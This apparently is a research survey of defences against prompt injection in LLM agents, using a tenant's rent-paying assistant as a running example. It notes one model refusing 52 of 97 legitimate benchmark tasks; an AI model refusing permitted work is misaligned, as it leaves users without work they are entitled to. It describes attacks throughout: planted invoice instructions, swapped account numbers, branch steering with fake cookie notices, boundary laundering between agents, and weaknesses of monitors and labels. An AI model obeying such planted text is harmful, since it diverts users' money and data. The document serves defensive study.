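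Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard are an extreme case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click can log a user in or delete data, depending on what is on the screen. To replace CFI's check on destinations, a gate needs to know what the tool will do with its argument in the current situation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that gets closer to this by checking the web requests that clicks produce.

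### Unobservable reasoning and varied runs

A monitor can check the address of each instruction a program executes. Between tool calls, however, a language model runs a large numerical computation over its whole context, and nobody can list the permitted steps. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) therefore finds that defences that constrain tool calls leave the agent's judgement unprotected. For example, if a tenant asks her assistant to book the best-reviewed plumber and a planted review changes its choice, the booking is still the kind of call she asked for.

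The cause of a tool call can also be hard to trace. Santos-Grueiro notes that a tool's name may come from a trusted list even though text from an untrusted source led the model to choose it. Without checkable steps, a cautious monitor has to treat everything the model has read as a possible influence on its next action. This is safe, but it makes many legitimate actions look suspicious.

Legitimate runs of an agent also vary much more than those of a typical program. Forrest and colleagues found sendmail's system calls regular enough to summarise in a small database. Foerster and colleagues compared the plans that models wrote for the same task, scoring their similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.393 for AgentDojo tasks and 0.001 for tasks that involved operating a computer. The team's own planning method, which prescribes a common structure, raised the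 average for computer tasks to 0.044. Those plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

A list of previously observed legitimate paths would therefore miss many others. A usable substitute would have to treat different paths to the same result as equivalent, without also accepting the attacker's path.

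### Different properties under one name

Control-flow integrity has no exact equivalent for agents, so papers use the term for different properties. Peters-Gill et al. and Foerster et al. use it to mean that the agent cannot leave a plan fixed in advance. Foerster et al. distinguish this from data-flow security, because false information on the screen can still steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), a study of instructions planted in an agent's long-term memory, instead audits control-flow integrity by observing which tools the agent chose and in what order. Such an audit can reveal a deviation but doesn't prevent one.

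*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) measures integrity by comparing an agent's behaviour with that of a reference agent that runs the original plan unchanged under the same monitor. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains a planted request for an extra payment. The reference agent pays at most once, while the hijacked agent pays twice. A list of approved payees would stop a payment to a stranger, but not a second payment to a company already on the list.

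*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has the least in common with control-flow integrity for programs, although its name is the most literal. The system is a filter that examines a request before it reaches the model, and it doesn't cover chains of tool calls. It divides the request into segments and ranks them in four levels, from highest priority to lowest: the system prompt, the developer's instructions, the user's message and retrieved documents. Lower-priority text may add content but must not override higher-priority text.

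The filter enforces this in three stages. It first searches the user's message and the documents for suspicious phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and computes a risk score, which never blocks a request on its own. Next, it looks for text formatted to look like a message from a more privileged source, and can remove the imitation markers. Finally, it blocks the request if lower-priority text contains a phrase from a list of forbidden directives.

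Alam and colleagues tested the filter on 150 samples they had put together themselves, 50 benign and 100 attacks. It intercepted every attack, raised no false alarms and added a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. These results are weak evidence about other attacks, because the rules match text patterns and the test attacks contained the kind of phrase the rules match. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrased attacks may get through, and David C warns against blocking known phrases for the same reason. The filter would also pass an invoice with nothing wrong except the account number. The false-alarm result is uncertain too, since a filter that wrongly blocked 6% of benign requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of letting all 50 through. This filter would block a security newsletter that merely quoted a forbidden phrase.

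Alam and colleagues say that CFI inspired their filter but that they did not transfer its theory. The filter has no graph of permitted actions and does not guarantee what the agent does after the request goes through. Santos-Grueiro therefore groups it with defences that reduce the number of unsafe calls a model proposes, rather than those that decide which calls may run.

### Reference monitors and Biba's rules

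The reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in 1972, fits many agent defences better than CFI because it doesn't require a list of legitimate paths. It is a component that checks every access to a protected resource against a policy, and it must be impossible to bypass, resistant to tampering and small enough to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, by assuming that any request from it could be hostile. The monitor should not be a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%.

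A monitor also needs a policy, and K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity model offers one. It assigns integrity levels to data and running programs. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program that reads data below its level drops to that data's level, and no program may modify anything above its current level. An agent that has read untrusted content can therefore no longer authorise a consequential action on its own. David C similarly recommends that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges, a rule he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

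For the tenant, this rule covers more than CFI does. Once the assistant has read the invoice, it can neither forward her mail nor send the rent to a changed account number. CFI would miss the second attack because it leaves the sequence of calls unchanged. However, the assistant also can't pay a genuine invoice until something trusted approves the payment, such as the tenant herself or ordinary code that compares the account number with one she saved earlier. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests stop reading them, and that attackers can try to deceive the person approving. They regard tasks in which untrusted content must drive an action as the deepest open problem for this approach.

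*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes requiring at least two independent sources to support a stored memory before it can gain authority over the agent's actions. The design draws on Biba and on the Clark–Wilson model, which divides responsibility for sensitive changes between different parties.

All of these rules depend on correct labels. A monitor that sees only tool inputs and outputs cannot observe how the model turned a stranger's sentence into a tool argument, so it must either treat everything after the first untrusted read as suspect or risk missing that the argument came from that sentence. The rules also apply only to actions, so they can't stop planted text that changes only what the assistant tells the tenant.

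## Can an agent's path be fixed before it reads untrusted content?

The landlord's invoice can add a step to the tenant's errand only because the model chooses its next tool call after reading the invoice. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models to prevent this. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but cannot call those tools, and the privileged model never receives its output. This dual-LLM pattern is the closest counterpart agents have to control-flow integrity (CFI).

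Willison published only a design. The best-known working version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's privileged model (the planner) writes its whole plan as a Python program before any tool runs. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes the program and makes the tool calls.

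### The rent errand as a program

For the tenant's request, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
email = search_mail("invoice from landlord")
bill  = quarantined_model(email, "find the amount and account number")
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
tell_user("Rent paid")
```

The planner wrote these lines from the request and the tool descriptions. Neither contained the amount or the account number, so the planner used variables for them. When the program runs, the interpreter searches the mailbox and stores the result in `email`, which the planner cannot read. The quarantined model extracts the two values, and the interpreter inserts them into the payment.

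Suppose the invoice contains a planted instruction to forward the tenant's mail to a stranger. The instruction may completely hijack the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, and the program has no line that forwards mail. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

If an attacker changes the account number, the payment goes to the wrong account, because the third line uses whatever account the quarantined model found. This is the agent equivalent of a data-only attack. CaMeL defends against it separately by labelling values with their sources and checking the labels before each call. If the plan passed the quarantined model's summary on to the tenant, a false claim about next month's rent would also reach her.

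Foerster and colleagues point out that a person or another program can also inspect an explicit plan before anything happens. The tenant could confirm that the plan for her errand contains exactly one payment. *CaMeLoT* (2026) automates part of this inspection by formally checking whether a CaMeL plan obeys rules about the order of events. A rule might require the tenant's approval before any payment, for example. If the plan can break a rule, the system gives the planner the sequence of events that would break it and has it try again.

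### What the fixed plan costs

On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

The seven-point loss is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks suit this design. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan along the way. Its example of a task that an agent can plan in full is the bill-paying task that resembles the tenant's errand.

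CaMeL also needs some preparation because its planner must write code to process tool results it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can read each result and adapt to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added the format of every tool's results to the tool descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done. They regard this as a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

### A graph with blanks

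*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the plan slightly. Its planner uses only the request to draw a tool-dependency graph, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow means that one call needs another's result. The planner leaves an argument blank if its value isn't available yet. The tenant's graph would have a mail search leading to a payment with a blank amount and account number. The agent makes the calls in order and fills in each blank from earlier results.

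Unlike CaMeL, IPIGuard lets the agent add calls to read-only tools during the run. If the landlord's email refers to an attachment, the agent can open it even if the plan didn't include that step, but it still can't forward mail. In a test with the small model GPT-4o-mini, allowing these extra calls raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 52.6% to 65.0%, but also raised the attack success rate from 3.2% to 4.8%. An and colleagues attribute the latter increase to harmless actions that AgentDojo counts as successful attacks, such as visiting a website the attacker named. Calling such actions harmless may be too generous, since the `ping` flaw in Claude Code showed that even a command that only tests a connection can leak data.

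The graph doesn't stop an attack that uses a tool the task already needs. An and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to pay for an order while planted text requests a transfer to a different account. To counter this, they prompt the model to propose a separate call for any instruction it finds while filling in a blank. The software doesn't run that call but returns a message saying it succeeded, and the model then fills in the original payment as if it had already dealt with the instruction.

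With the decoy and the extra reading, the average success rate of four standard attacks fell from 13.16% to 0.69%. The agent completed 67.0% of tasks without an attack, compared with 68.0% undefended, and used about 2.4 times as many tokens in one of the attack tests. But unlike the rest of the graph, the decoy depends on the model following its prompt. It also does not catch a wrong account number in an invoice that contains no instruction.

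### Passing work between agents

A system can be vulnerable even when each of its agents is protected, because a planted instruction can reach one agent's planner inside another agent's request, as the experiment with the job applicants showed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that the problem is general.

The proof covers agents arranged in a tree, where a parent calls a child as it would call a tool. It assumes that at least one tool returns untrusted content and that any agent can use the result of one call in the next. If a parent has the untrusted tool, some request will lead it to include the tool's result in its instructions to a child. If a child has the tool, it can return the result to its parent, which may then include it in a second request to the same child. Either way, a planner reads untrusted text as an instruction, so the system violates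 CFI even if each agent satisfies it.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request that one agent sends another into a message and a set of variables. The child agent's planner reads only the message, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. In the job applicant example, the message would be an instruction to send the attached summary to a colleague on Slack, and the summary would be a variable.

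To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents was a case of boundary laundering.

They also measured utility without attacks, both on this benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three of the five models:

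| Benchmark and model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| AssetOpsBench, GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| AssetOpsBench, Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |

Most of these figures have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its result there covers only the other 45. The newer models generally lost less than GPT-4.1, although Fable 5 lost about 20 points on AssetOpsBench.

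CaMeL had no measurable benefit for GPT-5.5 in this test, because no attack succeeded even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. In a large competition, some adaptive attacks worked against every frontier model included.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had committed to a plan before seeing the data. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The parent's plan had no check for this, so the run continued with the wrong data.

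The proof that multi-CaMeL preserves CFI also assumes that the interpreter tracks untrusted values correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter, like CaMeL's, can fail to treat a value as untrusted when it depends on untrusted content only through a condition. It could then let that value into a message.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that work by mouse and keyboard, which seem poorly suited to a fixed plan because they normally look at the screen before every action. In their version, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes branches for all the situations it expects. If the tenant's assistant had to use her bank's website, the plan might need branches for a closed browser, a cookie notice and a click that had no effect.

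At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "we are on the login page". The interpreter uses the answer to choose the next action. The plans have about 40 branches and average 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. On the same 60 tasks, these screen checks raised the share solved within three tries from 18% for CaMeL with a generic prompt to 58% for CaMeL-NOVA.

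Foerster and colleagues report that their design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without protection solved 109 of 339 tasks in a single try. The protected version solved 62 of those 109 (57%) when it had five tries at each, but only 31 (28%) on the first try. Several tries are useful only if something can pick out the successful one, and some tasks, such as paying the tenant's rent, can't be repeated to see which attempt works.

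They also report an improvement of up to 19% for smaller open models, which likewise compares several tries with one. With a single try each, the small model UI-TARS solved 60 of the 339 tasks without protection and 51 with it.

The choice of planner affected success much more than the choice of vision model, which looks at the screen. Three very different vision models gave success rates between 65% and 68% with five tries. Foerster and colleagues also tested nine planners, which completed between 4 and 12 of 17 tasks, with GPT-5 doing best. They expect the design to improve as planners do. The design used 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. A variant based on Fides, in which the planner writes one step at a time and can't see most results, used 29.6 times as many.

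### Branch steering

About 24 of the 40 branches in a typical CaMeL-NOVA plan depend on a model's description of the screen. An attacker who controls part of the screen can make that description false, and the interpreter then takes a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Control-flow integrity (CFI) still holds, because the planner itself wrote the harmful branch for a legitimate purpose.

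In their main test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Almost every plan for browsing the web includes a step to dismiss such notices, and the agent followed that step to a website the attacker controlled. Foerster and colleagues tried two countermeasures:

| Check | Attacks caught | Legitimate tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
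| Also have a second, independent model check the screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

These results don't show which check is better, because the second was tested on a harder version of the fake notice. The samples are also small, so catching 6 of 10 attacks is compatible with a true detection rate from about 26% to 88%. Nearly all the false alarms came from genuine cookie notices. Another attack, which subtly altered the pixels of an advertisement, got past both checks. The second check also raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

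Some attacks failed because the plan had searched specifically for a button, which the advertisement could not provide. Searching this narrowly may be more useful than either check. Foerster and colleagues suggest that it could limit what attackers can do.

The harm branch steering can do depends on what the plan already contains. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website with one false observation at a routine step. According to Foerster and colleagues, stealing money is harder, because the plan must already include a transfer and the agent must be logged in. The attacker also has to falsify at least two observations consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Leaking data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. The tenant's plan contains a payment, so these limits protect her less than they protect someone who is only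 browsing. In the four-line version of her errand, a single false account number is enough to divert the payment.

### Tasks that need a new plan

A fixed plan blocks steps that an attacker tries to add, but it also blocks useful steps that the planner didn't predict. Some tasks can't be planned in advance at all. If the tenant asks her assistant to do whatever the landlord's email says, the planner can't write the steps without reading the email.

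AgentDyn measures this loss with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, combined into 560 attack cases. Every task includes a step that the agent can discover only during the run, and a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, when the agent tries to pay the rent, the bank may reply that payments over $500 need a one-time code, which it has sent to the user's inbox.

With CaMeL, none of the 12 models completed any tasks, and no attacks succeeded. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72%. With DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but can approve departures from it, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases, compared with 37.8% without a defence.

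Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's score of zero to its fixed program, which is plausible since they chose tasks that need replanning. But their test set-up may also have contributed. They used CaMeL's official code and, because agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, instructed every agent to finish its task without asking. That instruction also ruled out having a person approve a change of plan. Their description of the set-up doesn't mention adding the formats of tool results, which CaMeL needed on other benchmarks. A planner told in advance that the bank might ask for a code could also have included a branch for it. Strong and weak models alike scored zero, which makes it less likely that planning ability was the only obstacle.

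None of the later studies that cite the result seems to have settled this. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests other defences on AgentDyn but leaves out CaMeL because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each environment. It sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open: 18 are fully specified, 30 leave some argument values open, and 12 leave the action itself open. Only the last group clearly resembles the tenant asking her assistant to do whatever an email says. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) cites the zero as evidence that CaMeL is too rigid for open-ended tasks. But the figure still rests on one experiment, and the much smaller loss for GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench suggests that it is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

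However, a fixed plan can fail when circumstances change. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, gives the example of an online service that has changed its address. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the same failing call, even though the updated documentation gives the new address. The paper argues that adding branches to the plan isn't a complete solution and that agents need a secure way to replan. This is difficult because the reason for replanning usually comes from content that an attacker could have written.

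*Kaer* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that replans only when part of a task fails. With each of two versions of GPT-5.6, it solved the same 8 of 14 tasks. Most of the others required information available only during the run, such as where some data was stored. In some of these, the first plan left out a data source, but every step reported success, so the system never replanned. Magentic-One, which reads all its agents' replies as it goes, completed most of those tasks but was among the least secure systems in the comparison.

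## Can each action be checked at the moment it is taken?

A fixed plan fails when the tenant's bank asks for a one-time code that the planner didn't expect. Other designs let the agent choose each step as it goes and use a reference monitor, or gate, to check every tool call before it takes effect. The gate might compare the call with a list of permitted calls, check where the information behind it came from, or require a separate authorisation for each part of the action.

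### Rules about tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a gate that enforces a written policy. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that meet them. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. The gate blocks any call that matches a forbid rule, even if an allow rule also matches, and any call that no rule covers. When a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message with the reason, so it can carry on with the rest of the task.

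Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It starts from the user's request and the tool descriptions, which the attacker doesn't control, and lists the calls the task seems to need. It can revise the policy during the task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain to-do email says, which a fixed plan can't handle. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email requests a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

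These revisions are a weak point because the model that writes them may have read planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that such text could lead the model to loosen the rules. Progent has two safeguards. The model first decides, without seeing what the tool returned, whether a revision is needed. After it writes the revision, a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the new policy with the old one.

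Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A revision from P to P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The gate adopts narrowings automatically. If P′ allows even one call that P doesn't, the revision is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, whatever an attacker persuades the model to write.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining utility. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically in this test, so the solver's check prevented nothing. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies, but it doesn't test the guarantee.

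When the first policy was never revised, the attack success rate was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was 0%. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address, so the 0% rate largely follows from the assumption. They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent isn't designed to stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires.

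On another benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Three adaptive attacks on the policy-revising model raised the AgentDojo rate only marginally. But Progent's developers chose those attacks, so an independent test is a better guide to its strength.

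### Labels that follow the information

A Progent rule can restrict an argument's value but doesn't track where the value came from. Information-flow control tracks the source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that attaches two labels to data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any of the data is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the data may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a summary of both.

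The gate checks these labels before each call. One policy allows a consequential action only if it is based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it, which limits the damage even if an attacker has taken control of the agent.

When the agent reads everything itself, these policies are as restrictive as Biba's rules, because a single untrusted email makes everything it proposes afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores a tool's result in a variable if it would lower the context's integrity, and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also request a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may be able to control that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy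 can let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Environment | No checks | Labels checked, nothing hidden | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered much of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies already let many tools run on untrusted data and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. A better model is less likely to help with banking, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file lowers the context's integrity, so the gate blocks the transfer. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended.

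An ordinary agent without the checks was successfully attacked 152 times, while Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks on any design that used them. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, all in Slack, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection. Their reasons for such corrections were that the gate had blocked the call, that the policy permitted it, or that the attack had changed only text.

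*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) hides data in a similar way but asks the user about risky uses of it. A trusted agent plans and calls tools, while an untrusted agent with few privileges reads outside content. The trusted agent refers to that content by codes such as #DATA0. If it uses a code in a sensitive call or in its final answer, the software shows the user the value, its source and its intended use, and asks whether to proceed. The software also asks before the trusted agent follows outside text as instructions, so the agent can still act on the to-do email with the user's approval.

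In tests with GPT-4o on a modified version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent and on none against one using Prompt Flow Integrity. Prompt Flow Integrity also reduced the share of tasks completed from 81% to 62%. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received an alert, since the user might then refuse.

### A missing label in Microsoft's release

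In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES on an agent that sorts GitHub bug reports, much like the one in the Cline attack. An attacker plants instructions in a report for the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent can read the file, but its contents are labelled private, and the rest of the run then counts as private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the gate blocks the comment or asks a person to decide.

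This works only if the developer has labelled the sources. If a tool has no label, the software treats its results as trusted and public. If the developer forgot to label the tenant's mail search, both protections would fail, because planted text in the invoice would count as trusted and her private mail would count as public. The gate would still run and approve every call, so nothing would seem wrong.

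Prompt Flow Integrity treats tool results as untrusted unless someone has marked them as trusted. A forgotten label therefore causes unnecessary alerts instead of allowing a hijack, and the mistake is much easier to notice. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default too.

### Authority for each part of an action

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), which Santos-Grueiro presented in July 2026, checks the parts of an action separately. The first check covers protected fields, such as a message's recipient, a file path or a record that someone has approved a change. Untrusted text can supply the value of such a field only after trusted code validates the value and releases it for that one field. For example, the agent may use a file path from an error log to decide which file to edit, but it can't use the log to choose the tool or mark the edit as approved.

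The second check covers effects and is meant for arguments that contain programs, such as software patches. Trusted code works out exactly which files a patch would change and how, and authorises that change rather than the text of the patch. The third check covers the call itself. Each call uses up a single-use permission, so planted text can't make the agent repeat an approved action.

All three authorisations must refer to the same manifest, which records the exact action, the state of the system it will act on and the policy version. If any of these changes after approval, the manifest no longer matches and the gate blocks the call. Approval for a patch therefore doesn't carry over to a later version of the code. In a small test, the full gate stopped all 20 attacks and allowed all six legitimate actions. Gates that lacked some of these checks stopped between 8 and 12 of the attacks.

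Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes, 199 of which ended with the task safely completed. He observed no escapes (actions that took effect without the required authority). The 720 episodes cover six defence conditions, and only some of them used the full gate, so the 199 completions don't measure CXI's utility.

The results of a test with coding agents are easier to interpret. Of 400 episodes, 231 ended in safe completion, and again there were no escapes. In 73 of the others, the software could not parse the model's output. In 61, the action's effect was not authorised, and in 35 the authorised action ran but didn't complete the task. With the gate in place, 42% of episodes therefore failed, although the parsing and task failures may be due more to the models than to the gate.

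The gate was needed because models often proposed unauthorised actions. In one set of adversarial cases, they chose unauthorised field values 196 times out of 300. An escape is a violation of the policy, so the absence of escapes shows only that the gate enforced its policy. If a validator wrongly accepts a thief's account number, the payment counts as authorised, not as an escape. Santos-Grueiro explicitly does not claim that the validators are complete or that the agent does its work well. He also assumes that every route to a tool passes through the gate and that nobody has compromised the computer running it.

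### The rent errand at each gate

The three effects that planted text can have on the tenant's errand fare differently:

| Gate | Forwarding her mail | Changed account number | False claim in the summary | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Blocked | Blocked if a rule fixes the account | Passes | The landlord's account number |
| FIDES | Blocked | Blocked if the account must come from a trusted source | Passes | Labels for each source and a policy for each tool |
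| Prompt Flow Integrity | Blocked | The tenant decides | The tenant decides | Trusted sources and sensitive tools |
| CXI | Blocked | Blocked unless a validator accepts the number | Passes | A class for every field, validators and a trusted record of the account |

All four can stop the forwarding, because nothing in the tenant's request authorises it. The changed account number is harder. With Progent, the outcome depends on the first policy, which the model writes before anyone has opened the invoice. Suppose that policy allows payments to any account. After the agent reads the invoice, the model may restrict payments to the account number it contains. This revision is a narrowing, so the gate adopts it without asking anyone, even if the number belongs to a thief. A safer first policy would use a number the tenant had saved earlier:

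```
allow search_mail  when sender = landlord's address
allow pay          when account = saved account
```

With FIDES, the invoice stays in a variable, and the quarantined model extracts the account number. The agent's decision to pay is then trusted, but the account number is not. Costa and colleagues describe policies that allow this combination and stricter ones that also require trusted arguments. The looser policies, which they used on AgentDojo, would allow the payment to the thief. The stricter policies would block it, but they would also block payment of an honest invoice unless the account number came from a trusted source, such as a list of saved payees.

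CXI treats the recipient as a protected field, so the account number in the email needs validation before the agent can use it. A validator could compare it with a trusted record of the landlord's account, but not if this is the tenant's first payment and no record exists. The single-use permission would also stop a second payment to the landlord.

Only Prompt Flow Integrity covers the false claim about next month's rent, because it treats the final answer as a sensitive use of data. It would require the tenant's approval for a summary that included text from the email. She could then see where the claim came from, but not whether it was true.

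### Who decides what to trust

In the published tests, researchers assigned the labels and wrote the policies themselves, often with knowledge that a developer wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues, for example, labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This is a fair way to test the gate, but it assumes that the labels cover every place an attacker might use, and in practice a developer has to guess where those places are.

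Kim and colleagues inspected 75 tools to write their policy. They chose to trust the user's private files, every address at the user's company, all websites ending in .gov or .edu, and two news organisations. These choices are reasonable for a test, but an attacker who gained control of a single university web page would be trusted too. Similarly, mail servers can authenticate the address of the tenant's landlord, but a thief who has broken into the landlord's mailbox sends mail from that address.

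Labelling each field separately reduces this problem, since an email's sender can be trusted while its body remains untrusted, but it takes more work. Santos-Grueiro's policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 fields, 85 of them protected, and came with 141 validator tests. A first audit found 18 problems, half of them serious. Some payloads that could change a system's behaviour had not been classified as such, and some approvals relied on ordinary text. He fixed these, but warns that policies written by other people would still need review.

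Software can assign some labels automatically. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted if an injection detector finds nothing wrong with it, but caution that this can weaken the guarantee. The gate would still apply its rules exactly, but an attack that fooled the detector would get through with a trusted label.

### How often to ask the user

Asking the user can resolve cases that no rule covers, but only if the requests are rare enough that she keeps reading them. Kim and colleagues' system raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for a system that asks before every tool call. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy revisions were expansions that needed approval. The two results aren't comparable, because one is a rate per task and the other is a share of revisions.

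Neither figure shows how well people would respond. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users might lack the expertise to judge an alert or approve it blindly for convenience, but they assume in their security results that an alert is enough. Shi and colleagues tested both approving everything and reviewing carefully, and the results differed by only one percentage point, which suggests that the model seldom proposed a harmful expansion in those tests. The reviewer would matter more if an attacker could get the model to propose one.

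Kim and colleagues also report that their system raised no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a sensitive action, even if that data is an honest invoice. The tenant would therefore see the same alert every month, with the same landlord and account number. In the month of an attack, only a few digits might differ. She could stop the alerts by choosing "Trust Always", but that would also stop them for any later email with the same source label, including one from a thief using the landlord's mailbox.

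The content of the approval request matters too. Prompt Flow Integrity shows the value and its source, so the tenant could at least compare the account number with her lease. Microsoft's version shows the tool and the label that caused the block, and the company describes these approvals as coarse. It wouldn't help her to see only that a payment depends on untrusted content, since every payment of an emailed invoice does. Progent could send fewer requests if its initial policy contained the saved account number. Paying any other account would then require expanding the policy, so the tenant would get a request only when the number had changed.

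## Can a hijack be recognised from the record of an agent's actions?

All four gates need policies, labels or validators before the agent starts work. Other checks start from the agent's trace. Some reconstruct what led to each call in the current run. Others record many runs without a hijack, use them to model normal behaviour and flag anything that deviates from it, much as Forrest and colleagues did with a mail program's system calls.

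### The rent errand as a graph

A bare trace lists calls in order. It doesn't show what led the agent to choose a tool or which text supplied an argument, so several of these checks turn it into a graph that includes both. In an ordinary month, the tenant's errand looks like this:

```
tenant's request  --led to-->    search_mail
tenant's request  --supplied-->  sender = landlord
search_mail       --returned-->  landlord's email
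tenant's request  --led to-->    pay
landlord's email  --supplied-->  amount, account number
```

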